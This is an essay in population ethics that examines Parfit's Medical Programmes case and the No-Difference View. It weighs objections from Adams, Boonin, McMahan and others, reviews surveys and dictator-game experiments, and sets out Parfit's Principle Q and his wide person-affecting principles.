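# Parfit's Medical Programmes and the No-Difference View

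## The two programmes and what the case assumes

The Medical Programmes is a thought experiment about a choice between two ways of preventing the same disability. A health service has planned two screening programmes and has money for only one. In Pregnancy Testing, doctors would test pregnant women for a condition that damages the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. In Preconception Testing, doctors would test women who hope to become pregnant for a different condition, and advise those who have it to wait two months before conceiving. Either way, 1,000 couples a year would have a child without the disability instead of a child with it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) judged the two programmes equally worthwhile.

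That judgement is contentious because only treatment during pregnancy makes a particular child better off. If a couple wait two months to conceive, they have a different child. Parfit nonetheless held that the reason to prevent a lower quality of life is equally strong whether the same people or different people would live the better lives. He called this the No-Difference View.

### Why a two-month delay changes who is born

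Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the egg, and after a month or more the egg would have been different too. Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), the chapter that contains the medical case, bases the Time-Dependence Claim on these facts. According to this claim, if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. The claim allows a full month so that philosophers can accept it even if they disagree about whether a child from the same egg and a different sperm would have been you. The wait in Preconception Testing is two months, well over that limit.

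A Same People Choice affects neither who will exist nor how many people will exist. A Same Number Choice affects who will exist but not how many, and a Different Number Choice affects both.

Choices that change who exists cause trouble for a natural way of thinking about harm. Take Parfit's example, Depletion. A community must decide whether to deplete certain resources or conserve them. Depletion would make life slightly better for the next few centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been under Conservation. The obvious objection is that Depletion harms the people of those later centuries. But the two policies would change the details of everyone's lives. People would marry different partners and conceive at different times, and after a century or two there would be nobody alive who would have been born under both policies. (How many of us, Parfit asks, would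 have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars?)

On the standard comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Oxford medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson (2024) adopts this account for cases of this kind in *The Two-Tier Problem*. Depletion does not harm the later people in this sense, because their lives are worth living and they would never have existed under Conservation. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) imagines polling everyone who ever lives after the choice of Depletion, and they would all have reason to be glad of it. Yet most people who think about the case believe that there is some moral reason against Depletion. The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with a choice that leads to worse-off people when those people would otherwise never have existed.

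We can ask what the reason against Depletion is, and also whether it is weaker than it would have been if the same people were going to live in those centuries whatever the community did. The Medical Programmes bears on the second question. Depletion is poorly suited to answering it, since we have to compare it with an imaginary world in which human reproduction works differently. The medical case offers effects that change who will live and effects that don't, in equal amounts, within a single choice.

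### The case in full

Two rare conditions, J and K, are the only causes of a disability that 2,000 children a year are now born with. (Parfit, writing in 1984, said "handicap".) Only special tests can detect either condition. If a pregnant woman has Condition J, the child she is carrying will have the disability unless she receives a simple treatment. Any child a woman conceives while she has Condition K will have the disability. Condition K is untreatable but always disappears within two months. Either programme would test millions of women and halve the number of children born with the disability each year.

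| Programme funded | Children of the 1,000 couples affected by Condition J | Children of the 1,000 couples affected by Condition K | Born with the disability each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Disabled | Disabled | 2,000 |
| Pregnancy Testing | The same children, not disabled | Disabled | 1,000 |
| Preconception Testing | Disabled | Different children, not disabled | 1,000 |

Suppose the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing. Doctors would otherwise have cured each disabled child of a mother with Condition J, so the decision is worse for every one of these children. If the planners cancel Preconception Testing instead, there will be just as many disabled people, but their mothers will have had Condition K. If that programme had gone ahead, their parents would have waited and had other children. These people owe their existence to the cancellation, and it is not worse for any of them.

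Courts have met the same problem in "wrongful life" lawsuits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* compares with Preconception Testing. In these lawsuits, a disabled child claims that negligent medical staff failed to warn the parents of a risk or to offer them tests. Proper testing could only have enabled the parents to have a different child, not cured this one. Negligence law requires that the defendant made the claimant worse off, so most courts have felt forced to reject the child's claim.

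The table also shows that the children of the couples with Condition J exist whichever programme the planners fund, so only the couples with Condition K have different children depending on the choice. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) uses the term Mixed Same Number Cases for choices like this, in which both outcomes contain the same number of people and some but not all of the people exist in both.

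### What the stipulations rule out

Parfit's assumptions are meant to rule out reasons unrelated to who exists for preferring one programme. The two simplest are that there is only enough money to fund one programme, and that both would achieve results in the same number of cases, so neither is better value.

The case assumes that the disability is not trivial, but that life with it is clearly worth living. Without the second assumption, cancelling Preconception Testing might be bad for the children who come into existence as a result. Jeff McMahan, in *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities*, points out that a life in which the bad decisively outweighs the good can be bad for the person living it, even though never existing would not have been better for anyone. Children with such lives would have a complaint of their own, which would make the contrast between the two groups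 less clear.

Parfit assumes that the people whom Pregnancy Testing would have cured do not know this. If they knew, their disability might be harder to bear. They would then be worse off than the disabled people in the other outcome, which would be an ordinary reason to favour Pregnancy Testing. Parfit adds that nobody deliberately conceals the fact from them, presumably because concealing it would be objectionable in itself.

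Finally, neither kind of testing could begin for a year, so none of the children in question has been conceived when the planners choose. The fetuses that doctors will treat under Pregnancy Testing do not exist yet, which makes a common summary of the case, that this programme cures existing fetuses, inexact. Both programmes affect only future people, all of whom will grow up, so we can compare them without taking a view on the moral status of a fetus.

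The delay creates a complication, because if the women with Condition J have not yet conceived their children, the choice of programme could affect which children they have. Tiny changes in people's lives alter when they conceive, and Preconception Testing would send millions of women for a test just when they intend to start trying for a child. Some of those women would later have Condition J, so in practice funding Preconception Testing would change the identity of many of the children whom Pregnancy Testing could have cured. The case must therefore also assume that only the women with Condition K change when they conceive. This assumption is harmless in a thought experiment, but a real planner could not rely on it.

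The assumption of equal numbers is also hard to maintain in real medicine. Wilkinson describes a choice modelled on the epilepsy drug sodium valproate, which causes birth defects in about one in ten fetuses whose mothers take it. A health authority could detect pregnancies early and switch the women to another drug, or it could require effective contraception for as long as they take this one. To keep the example a Same Number Choice, Wilkinson has to assume that contraception only postpones conception, but it might also lead these women to have fewer children.

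### Are the burdens on parents equal?

Parfit says the two programmes would benefit different couples but the same number of them, so the effects on parents and on everyone else would be "morally equivalent".

Under either programme, 1,000 couples have a child without the disability, but the burdens on the women may differ. A woman with Condition J undergoes a simple treatment while pregnant. A woman with Condition K has to postpone a pregnancy she wants, and if she is near the end of her fertile years, she runs some risk of losing the chance to have a child. Perhaps waiting is still the lighter burden if the treatment is unpleasant. We can't tell from the description of the case which is worse.

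Parfit returned to the subject of burdens in 2017, in a reply to the philosopher David Boonin. In Boonin's example, Wilma conceives a child with a disability or disease, when she could have conceived a healthy one, to avoid the inconvenience of taking some pills. Boonin thinks it defensible to say that Wilma does nothing wrong, since her act is worse for no one. Parfit considers the rejoinder that in most such cases the parent could do better only by taking a significant burden on herself. He replies that how much morality can demand of us is a separate matter, and that the question about non-identity is clearest when the better alternative would be worse for nobody. Wilkinson makes the same assumption about effects on parents and on wider society.

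As a method this seems fair to me or anyone else who wants to isolate one factor, but it has a price.

 

Someone who prefers Pregnancy Testing because waiting is hard on couples has not disagreed with the No-Difference View. That person has changed the case.

### Does the disability make lives go worse?

The comparison also depends on the disability lowering the quality of the children's lives. If it does not, neither programme benefits them. McMahan thinks there can be good reasons to prevent the existence of a disabled person, but he treats the claim that a disability makes a life go less well as only a generalisation. He says that, for most disabilities, there is no reason to believe they necessarily make a life worse, and that some disabled people have conspicuously better lives than most people without disabilities.

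Hallvard Lillehammer goes further in *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem*, which discusses a deaf couple, Sharon and Candace, who choose a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family and have two deaf children. He argues that whether deafness threatens the children's interests depends on where they will live. These children will grow up in a strong deaf community, with sign language and better than average prospects in education and work. Their parents also have their own reasons, such as wanting a family that flourishes within that community, and an impartial comparison of possible lives leaves those reasons out. Lillehammer rejects the No-Difference View partly for this reason, though he does not think the defence of Sharon and Candace extends to every disability.

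This argument is stronger for parents than for planners. Lillehammer allows that there is a strong case for impartiality when whole populations face questions of social policy, and officials dividing a public budget are closer to that situation than to Sharon and Candace's. The point about quality of life still holds. Calling something a disability does not establish that it makes lives go worse, so the case needs a separate stipulation that it does.

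The case also does not need to involve disability. In his 2017 paper, Parfit imagines Ruth, who is pregnant and whose child will die of a disease at forty unless Ruth takes a painless treatment. He also imagines Clare, who will conceive a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but could wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to eighty. Two programmes built around Ruth and Clare would present a choice with the same structure.

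Many disabled people also find screening insulting because it implies that it can be better if someone with a disability like theirs never exists. McMahan replies that preferring to have a non-disabled child is a judgement about how a life would go, not about the worth of the person living it. He argues that most of us would think it better to have a child with a normal life expectancy than a different child who would die before thirty, and that thinking this does not disparage people who die young.

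McMahan admits that this reply has limits. Most people who seek screening do so because they expect a disabled child to be a heavier burden on them, not out of concern for impartial value, and a public programme officially recognises that expectation, which may be hurtful. When the only alternative to having a disabled child is having no child, McMahan can answer that parents of disabled children typically come to believe that their lives are better for having had them, and that this belief is as well founded as their earlier reluctance. He doubts that this answer works when the alternative is a different child without the disability, as it is for a woman with Condition K. In that case he can say only that the claim of extra burden is a broad generalisation, and that hardly anyone is the best child their parents could have had.

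Parfit stipulates that the two programmes have equal effects on existing people, which rules out one possible reason to favour Pregnancy Testing. Both programmes treat the disability as worth preventing, but only Preconception Testing prevents it by arranging for a different person to be born, and disabled people might well find that more hurtful than an offer of treatment. Although the thought experiment excludes this difference, it would still matter to a health service with a real budget.

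### Three possible answers

With all of this held fixed, the programmes differ only in that cancelling Pregnancy Testing is worse for particular people, while cancelling Preconception Testing is not. Parfit saw three possible views on how much such a fact matters: it might make all the difference, some difference or no difference.

If the fact makes all the difference, only comparative benefits and harms count, and there is no moral reason to prefer that better-off people exist rather than worse-off ones. Wilkinson calls this the Great Difference View, a label he takes from Tony Hope and John McMillan. On this view, the effects on children give the planners no reason to fund Preconception Testing, however many disabilities it would prevent. If the fact makes some difference, comparative and non-comparative effects both matter, but comparative ones matter more. This is the Two-Tier View, also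 called the Some Difference View. Its supporters would fund Pregnancy Testing when the numbers are equal and would switch to Preconception Testing if it prevented enough extra cases, though they would need to explain how many are enough. On the No-Difference View, the planners have no reason to favour either programme when the numbers are equal, but even a small advantage in numbers would decide which to fund.

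## Why Parfit judged the programmes equal, and whether others agree

Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and he knew of more people who agreed than disagreed. But he said his judgement was "not merely an intuition", because he had reached it by reasoning. If the reasoning is sound, it doesn't much matter how many people agree with him.

### The argument

The J children are the disabled children who would be born if the planners cancelled Pregnancy Testing, and the K children are those who would be born if they cancelled Preconception Testing. Parfit reasons as follows.

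1. Whichever programme the planners cancel, the same number of people will have the disability.
2. Only one difference between the J children and the K children might matter: doctors could have cured the J children, who do not know this.
3. This unknown fact does not make the J children worse off than the K children would have been.
4. So the two outcomes are equally bad.
5. Since curing the J children would not reduce the number of people with the disability, the planners ought to choose to cure them only if they have a stronger claim to be cured.
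6. They do not have a stronger claim. If doctors could cure the K children, the K children would have an equal claim, so the J children would merely be luckier.
7. So the two programmes are equally worthwhile.

Parfit adds that he would judge Preconception Testing the better programme if it would achieve results in a few more cases. Earlier in the same chapter, he says that we can compare how well off people are only roughly, so two people may not be exactly equal even though neither is worse off. When two options are only roughly comparable, a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other. For example, someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. Since Parfit thinks a few extra cases would make Preconception Testing better, he must mean that the programmes are equal,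 or very close to it, and not just hard to rank.

Whichever programme the planners fund, 1,000 people a year exist because of their choice. These are the K children or, if the planners fund Preconception Testing, the other children that the couples with Condition K have instead. So although the K children, unlike the J children, owe their existence to the decision that leaves them disabled, this is not a further difference between the outcomes that step 2 leaves out.

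### Worse off than whom?

Given Parfit's assumptions, step 3 is true. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 compares the J children with other people, the K children. Anyone who thinks comparative harm matters will want to compare how the J children are with how they would have been if doctors had treated their mothers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a life with the disability has a value of 60 and a life without it has a value of 80. If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, the 1,000 children of couples with Condition J have lives at 60, and the 1,000 children of couples with Condition K have lives at 80. If they cancel Preconception Testing, the two values switch. The total is 140,000 in both cases, but only cancelling Pregnancy Testing makes anyone worse off, because 1,000 people each lose 20 units. Suppose that each unit a particular person loses makes an outcome worse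 by an extra amount *w*, on top of its effect on the total. Cancelling Pregnancy Testing is then worse by 20,000*w*, so Step 4 follows only if *w* is zero, which is the No-Difference View.

So the first half of the argument also needs the premise that the value of an outcome depends on how many people live at each level of wellbeing, whoever they are. Supporters of the Two-Tier View reject this premise, and step 3 gives them no reason to accept it.

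Parfit suggests why we might overrate the possibility of a cure. He grants that it would be relevant if curing the J children reduced the number of people with the disability. In ordinary life it usually would, so we are used to thinking that a curable disability gives us more reason to act than an incurable one. In the Medical Programmes, the planners have one budget and the numbers are the same either way, so that reason is missing. This might explain away some people's preference for Pregnancy Testing, but it won't persuade someone who has noticed that the numbers are equal and still thinks the J children's loss counts for something.

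### An equal claim to an impossible cure

Step 6 seems odd. Parfit says the K children would have an equal claim to be cured if we could cure them, but we can't. Preconception Testing would not cure them either, since it would mean that they never existed.

If a person's claim depends only on how badly off they are, Parfit is right that the J children and the K children have equal claims, since both groups are equally badly off. If it also depends on what anyone can do for the person, the J children have a claim to be cured and the K children have none.

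Appealing to luck doesn't settle whether the programmes are equal. If two patients have the same illness and a drug works for only one of them, that patient is merely luckier, but this is no reason to withhold the drug. Parfit could agree, because giving the drug reduces the number of people who are ill. His argument therefore depends on step 5, which says that once the numbers are equal, only a stronger claim could justify curing the J children. Supporters of the Two-Tier View have no reason to accept step 5, because they think the fact that treatment would make these particular children better off is already an extra reason to provide it.

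The K children may have a different kind of complaint. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a critical notice of Parfit's book, the philosopher Robert Adams discusses a 1986 paper by James Woodward, who wanted to give the rights of future people a larger role in these cases. If children have a right to start life without the disability, the planners might wrong the K children by cancelling Preconception Testing, even though this makes none of them worse off. Adams doubts that rights and fairness can play as large a role as Woodward hoped. But Woodward's examples persuaded him that we can sometimes owe people compensation for harm from an act, even if their lives are worth living and they would never have existed without it.

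In *Comments* (1986), Parfit responded to critics in the same volume of *Ethics*. He had already explained in *Reasons and Persons* why he thought rights could not be the whole answer. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* that his life was well worth living. Parfit thought it would have been better if the man's mother had waited. He did not think we could explain this by saying that she violated her son's right to a good start in life, because the son was glad to be alive and could waive that right.

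The K children could waive such a right for the same reason. But the J children can be glad to be alive and still object that doctors could have cured them, since they would have existed either way. If Parfit is right about the man who wrote to *The Times*, the two groups don't have the same complaint, which makes it harder to accept that their claims are equal.

### From equal outcomes to equal reasons

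Even if step 4 is true and the outcomes are equally bad, the planners might have more reason to avoid one of them. If you have promised a lift to one of two neighbours who would benefit equally, the two outcomes may be equally good apart from the promise, but you have more reason to take the neighbour you promised. Parfit does discuss what the planners ought to do in steps 5 and 6, but the only extra reason he considers there is a stronger claim to be cured.

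Some philosophers judge outcomes and acts by different standards. Boonin accepts that Wilma's choice in the pills example makes things go much worse, but denies that it is wrong, because it is worse for no one. Someone with a similar view could accept that the two medical outcomes are equally bad and still choose Pregnancy Testing, because only cancelling that programme would be worse for anyone.

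In 2017 Parfit answered Boonin with the principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other act would not be worse for anyone, would violate no one's rights and would have no other moral flaw. This is a good reply in Wilma's case, since she could have had a healthy child without making anyone worse off. But the principle doesn't apply to the Medical Programmes, because funding Preconception Testing is worse for the J children.

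Parfit also concedes a point in that paper that fits the Two-Tier View better than his own view. He allows that we may think it more important to avoid giving people reasons to regret what we did to them than to give people reasons for gratitude, but adds that this would be only a difference of degree. He was discussing whether we wrong anyone by failing to create happy people, not how to choose between two screening programmes, but a difference of degree is enough to decide between the programmes when the numbers are equal.

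Adams questions step 4 more generally, asking whether we can rank whole futures as better or worse when they contain entirely different people in vastly different numbers. He would rather base our concern for the future on loyalty to humanity's shared projects, such as building a more just society and passing on science and the arts. His worry is less pressing for the medical programmes, where the numbers are the same and the outcomes differ only in who has one disability.

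### Adams's eleven-year-olds

Adams was not sure that he shared Parfit's verdict. He argued that even if we do share it, it shows at most how we think about people who are not yet born. To support this, he changed the case so that Condition J is a disease of children rather than of pregnant women. It does no harm if doctors treat it by the age of eleven, but otherwise causes the disability after puberty. The health service can test eleven-year-olds for Condition J or test women who hope to conceive for Condition K. Adams thinks most of us would prefer to test the eleven-year-olds, unless the other programme were much more efficient.

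This example is a problem for Parfit's argument because none of the seven steps mentions that the children do not yet exist, so we can repeat them for the eleven-year-olds. The same number of people will have the disability either way. The untreated eleven-year-olds will not know that doctors could have cured them, and they will be no worse off than the K children would have been. If the strength of a claim depends on how badly off someone is, their claim is no stronger than the K children's. So the argument implies that the health service has no more reason to test the eleven-year-olds than to test the women. If Adams is right that it does have more reason, at least one step is false.

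A defender of Parfit could say that we owe special duties to people who already exist. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017) suggest this in *Zika, contraception and the non-identity problem* about a similar choice, between curing an eight-year-old's cancer and screening embryos so that a child is born who will not develop it. They think the extra reasons to cure the eight-year-old may come from the duties of parents, health professionals and society to a child who already exists. This reply would save Parfit's verdict on the original case, but it would also concede that equal outcomes and equal need do not always give us equal reasons. Parfit would have to add a premise explaining why nothing similar applies to future people whose identity does not depend on our choice.

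### Parfit's expectation of agreement

Parfit had hoped that others would react to these cases as he did. When he first noticed that policies like Depletion would be worse for no one, he did not become less concerned about their effects, and he found many other people didn't either. In 2017 he recalled assuming that most people would accept the No-Difference View, but wrote, "That is not yet true." Some who had thought about the problem still believed that an act cannot be wrong, or make things go worse, if it is worse for no one. Many others held a Two-Tier View. *Non-Identity Matters, Sometimes* (2013) also dissents, arguing that the difference is sometimes morally significant and using findings from social psychology to deflect counterexamples.

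Parfit was describing people who had studied the problem, most of them presumably philosophers. Researchers have since tested whether the wider public reacts the same way, using two surveys about the Zika virus and two experiments in which people shared money.

### Choosing between responses to Zika

Zika is usually a mild infection, but in pregnancy it can cause congenital Zika syndrome, which often involves an abnormally small head and intellectual disability. Health authorities can control the mosquitoes that carry the virus, or they can provide contraception so women can delay pregnancy until the risk has fallen. The first approach is supposed to protect children who would exist anyway, and the second leads to different children being born.

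The match with Parfit's case is loose, because mosquito control would also change who some of the children are. Doolabh and colleagues (2017) point out that even the time it takes to put on insect repellent could change which sperm reaches the egg.

For that paper they surveyed 93 people, almost all from the United States, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told respondents that the two approaches would prevent the same number of cases. On a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for mosquito control, the average answer was 4.91. The researchers then explained the non-identity problem and asked again. The average moved slightly towards contraception, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected more people to choose mosquito control once they saw that it benefits particular children. The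 result suggests that people preferred mosquito control for some other reason, but the sample was small and the researchers had not asked for reasons.

*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey, which recruited people through an advertisement on the website of *Aeon*, a magazine of ideas. Of the 1,313 people who started, 763 finished. They were an unusual group: half had a graduate degree, 47% had studied philosophy at university and 20% had already read about the non-identity problem. Overall, 52% preferred mosquito repellent and 37% preferred contraception. After the explanation, the average moved slightly towards repellent, from 4.26 to 4.40. The shift was statistically significant and came mostly from people who had preferred contraception and now had no preference.

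When respondents explained their choices, 135 mentioned non-identity. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced them, 5 said it had influenced them somewhat, and 14 said it had determined their choice. The researchers classed the 116 as holding the No-Difference View.

That is 86% of those who mentioned the problem but only 15% of the whole sample, and we can't tell what the other 628 people thought about it. The figure also includes people who preferred contraception, who could hardly have given concern for particular children as their reason. Among those who preferred repellent and mentioned non-identity, 66% said it had not influenced them, so about a third gave it some weight. Many respondents also rejected the terms of the choice. The most common reason for preferring repellent was that contraception limits reproductive freedom, and others thought one approach would work better, although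 the survey said both were equally effective.

Their answers about Depletion raise a different doubt, because most respondents thought that choosing it would be wrong but 81% also thought it would harm people. Parfit thinks Depletion is just as objectionable even though it makes nobody worse off. People who think it harms the later generations may agree with his conclusion because they have misunderstood the case, or because they think an act can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. The 2019 survey did not include the Medical Programmes, which only the published paper describes.

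### Sharing money

People's choices with money might reveal more than their stated opinions. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, describe and partly repeat an experiment that Kopec and Bruner published in 2022. Both experiments use the dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much of it to give to a stranger.

Kopec and Bruner invented a version in which the size of the gift determines who receives it. Each of eleven possible recipients is matched to one amount, from nothing to a dollar in ten-cent steps. If a player gives ten cents, the money goes to the person matched to ten cents, who could not have received more because a larger gift would have gone to somebody else. The people not chosen never learn about the decision.

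About 177 players chose how much to give in each version. The average gift fell from 23% of the dollar in the ordinary game to 15.5% in the new one, and the share of players who kept everything rose from 32% to 45%. Most players in the new version said that giving nothing did no harm. Kopec and Bruner concluded that the non-identity problem might seriously weaken people's motivation to act on problems like climate change.

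But the new version also has eleven possible recipients, while the ordinary game has one. People tend to be less generous when more people are in need, and a player who cares about equality might not want to give fifty cents to one person while ten others get nothing. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota therefore added a third game, with eleven possible recipients and a random draw to decide who gets the gift. If players gave less only because there were more recipients, they should give equally little in this game.

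Their 823 participants, all US residents, played the three games in random order. The average gift did not differ significantly between games in participants' first decisions, which are the closest comparison with the earlier experiment. People who began with Kopec and Bruner's version gave slightly more, if anything, and the estimate is precise enough that an eight-cent drop like theirs is very unlikely. Across all three decisions, people gave 1.4 cents less in that version than in the ordinary game, but they also gave 1.1 cents less when the recipient was random. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota conclude that the number of recipients explains the drop, and that most people hold the No-Difference View.

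The first conclusion is better supported than the second. About two-thirds of participants gave the same amount in all three games, but 12% gave less when their gift determined the recipient than when the recipient was random. Equal splits were also significantly rarer in that version than in the random one, although the averages were about the same. So a minority may have cared about the difference. The researchers had also expected people's behaviour in the games to predict whether they thought depleting resources harms future generations, but it did not.

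The games are also very different from Parfit's case. All eleven potential recipients exist, so the ten who get nothing miss out on money, whereas the people who would have been born under a different policy never exist. The players were also weighing a stranger's interests against their own, while Parfit's planners gain nothing from either programme, so someone might keep the whole dollar in every version of the game and still think that Pregnancy Testing should come first.

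None of the four studies asked people to choose between the Medical Programmes. A survey could do this by first checking that respondents accept that the numbers are equal, then asking how many extra cases Preconception Testing would have to prevent before they would fund it instead.

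## Which principle could explain the No-Difference View

Parfit's reasoning assumed that the value of an outcome depends on how many people live at each level of wellbeing, whoever they are. If that is right, a general principle should explain it and also cover Depletion and other choices that change who exists. Parfit proposed one such principle in 1984 and a different one in 2017.

### Principle Q

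The 1984 principle is the Same Number Quality Claim, which Parfit shortened to Q. According to Q, when two possible outcomes contain equally many people, the worse outcome is the one in which people's quality of life is lower, whether or not they are the same people. Q is impersonal because it does not depend on whether anyone is worse off than they would have been. It gives us a reason against Depletion and gives the planners a reason to fund Preconception Testing rather than nothing.

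But Q does not imply that the two programmes are equally worthwhile. The disability is equally common whichever one the planners fund, so quality of life is the same in both outcomes. According to Q, a lower quality of life makes an outcome worse, but Q does not rule out that other things do too. Supporters of the Two-Tier View can accept Q and still fund Pregnancy Testing if they add that a low quality of life is even worse when the people who have it could have been better off.

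To reach the No-Difference View, Parfit had to rule out that addition. He contrasted Q with a principle he called V, "It is bad if people are affected for the worse." The two agree whenever the same people will exist whatever we do. Where they conflict, Parfit thought we should follow Q and give V no weight of its own. He compared V to the claim that it is wrong to enslave white people, which is true but draws a distinction where there is none. However, he dismissed V because he thought it gives the wrong answers about Depletion and the Medical Programmes. Those answers are wrong only if the No-Difference View is correct, so dismissing V adds no support to the view.

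In 2017 Parfit said that appealing to impersonal principles like Q had been "a bad mistake". His reason was that many people reject such principles because they think the part of morality concerned with wellbeing should be about what is good or bad for people, and he now believed he could give them an explanation of that kind. He had not come to think that Q ranks outcomes wrongly.

The bioethics chapter *Creating Human Beings* gives one reason for distrusting a wholly impersonal morality. If all that matters is total wellbeing, then killing a healthy twenty-year-old is no worse, other things being equal, than using contraception and so not having a child whose future would have been as good. Q avoids this result only because it does not compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Parfit always accepted that Q needed a wider theory behind it.

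### Existential benefits

Parfit's later explanation starts from McMahan's idea that causing someone to exist with a life worth living is good for that person, who receives an existential benefit.

The standard objection is that a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been, and never existing would not have been worse for you. Parfit replies that the goodness of most benefits does not consist in a comparison. A sports team is good only in relation to the teams it plays, but friendship is good for you because of what it is like, even though having friends is also better than having none.

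Parfit also argues from harms to benefits. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Causing Sam to have this life would be bad for him, even though he wouldn't otherwise have existed to be better off. Parfit thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that causing someone to have a happy life can be good for that person.

Parfit's wide person-affecting principle relies on existential benefits. It holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have. The people who benefit need not be the same in both outcomes. If Clare conceives now, she benefits her child, who will live to forty, but much less than she could have benefited a different child who would have lived to eighty.

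Narrow person-affecting principles count only what is better or worse for particular people. Under Parfit's Weak Narrow Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Under one of the two strong versions, an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, and under the other, an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one.

### The programmes in numbers

Suppose a life without the disability has a value of 100 and a life with it has a value of 70, where a life with a value above zero is worth living. If the planners fund neither programme, 2,000 children have lives worth 70 each, a total of 140,000.

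| | Pregnancy Testing | Preconception Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Children of the 1,000 couples affected by Condition J | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 1,000 × 70 = 70,000 |
| Children of the 1,000 couples affected by Condition K | 1,000 × 70 = 70,000 | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 |
| Total | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Gain over funding neither, on the wide principle | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Gain over funding neither, counting only comparative benefits | 30,000 | 0 |

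Pregnancy Testing gives each of 1,000 children 30 more units than that child would otherwise have had, for a total gain of 30,000. Preconception Testing replaces 1,000 existential benefits of 70 units with 1,000 of 100 units, which is an equal gain on the wide principle. If Preconception Testing worked for 1,100 couples, its gain would be 33,000, and on this principle the planners should prefer it.

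If only comparative benefits count, choosing Preconception Testing over Pregnancy Testing would be worse for 1,000 children and better for none.

The wide principle says only that an outcome is "in one way" worse. Like Q, it is compatible with the view that comparative losses make things worse in a further way. The principle therefore does not establish the No-Difference View by itself, and Parfit has to show that we should reject even the Weak Narrow Principle.

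In one argument against the Weak Narrow Principle, Parfit compares two outcomes. In the first, Tom suffers fifty years of pain and Harry suffers one day. In the second, Tom never exists, Dick exists instead and suffers one day of pain, and Harry suffers two days. The second outcome is worse for Harry and, in the comparative sense, better for no one. Parfit says the principle therefore implies that the second outcome is worse, which is absurd.

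This is a decisive objection to the view that only comparative effects matter. But Parfit's principle, as he states it, is only that the second outcome is in *one way* worse, which is true because Harry has an extra day of pain. Someone who counts both kinds of effect can agree that Tom's fifty years matter far more. The example shows that comparative losses are not all that matters, but the No-Difference View requires a stronger claim.

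### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit had described wide principles in *Reasons and Persons* and had seen that they would explain Q. He rejected the version that adds up everyone's benefits because it seems to lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any large population with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If there are enough of these people, their small benefits add up to a greater total.

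In 2017 he combined that version with another. On his Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if people together receive more benefit, and in another way better if each person receives more. Suppose that one million people could live at level 1,000, or a hundred billion people could live at level 1. The second population receives a hundred times more benefit in total, but each member receives a thousand times less. Parfit thinks the loss to each matters more, so he considers the smaller population better.

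He did not claim to have solved the problem. He accepted that someone who believes a greater total is always in one way better might use that belief as a premise in more complicated arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. The medical case does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because both programmes lead to the same number of people at each level and so are equal on both parts of the dual principle.

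### Only effects on particular people matter

The Great Difference View rejects both Q and the wide principle. Jan Narveson, whose work in the 1960s and 1970s began much of this debate, held that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to make happy people. Heyd argues in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* that an act that harms no one cannot be wrong, and that an act does not harm people who owe their existence to it. If so, cancelling Preconception Testing does not wrong the children of the couples with Condition K, and there are no other children it could wrong.

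Narveson's slogan is most attractive when the question is whether to have an extra child. Many of us doubt that a couple have any moral reason to add a happy person to the world. Parfit points out that we can share this doubt and still think that, if someone is going to exist, it would be better for that to be the person with the better life. Preconception Testing raises only the question of who will exist, because the couples will have a child either way. Parfit also notes that the slogan has no plausible counterpart for suffering, since creating miserable people is just as bad as making existing people miserable.

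Heyd extends his reasoning from who is born to what he calls biographical identity. He argues that we do nothing wrong in raising a child under one biographical identity when another would have been more advantageous. This argument may prove too much, because if a disability from birth shapes a person's biography deeply enough, the argument would also threaten the case for Pregnancy Testing, the programme that is supposed to plainly benefit someone.

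A third defence would explain away the belief that Clare ought to wait. Williams (2013), in *Possible Persons and the Problem of Prenatal Harm*, attributes to the bioethicist Rebecca Bennett the view that our reactions to such cases are strong preferences with no moral character. People can certainly mistake a preference for a moral judgement, and prospective parents do have preferences about their children. But this is less likely to explain our reaction to Depletion, where the people affected live centuries later and we would gain by not caring.

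### Boonin's separation of outcomes from acts

Boonin concludes that Wilma, in the pills example, makes things go much worse but does nothing wrong. He admits that this seems implausible at first, and tries to make it less so by comparing Wilma with people who could save a distant child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an aid agency. Most of us think it would be better if they gave the money, but not that they act wrongly if they keep it.

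Boonin concedes that his view is harder to accept when a society chooses a risky energy policy that gives it a slightly higher standard of living but kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Those people would not have existed under a safer policy, so on his view the choice is not wrong. He accepts this because he thinks every other solution is less plausible. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* also objects that Boonin's argument has a further implication. If we could create either a person with an excellent life or a different person whose life is not worth living, both options would be permissible.

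The comparison with aid does not affect Parfit's reply to Boonin. Parfit's principle covers only cases in which the better option is worse for no one, and giving money away makes the giver worse off.

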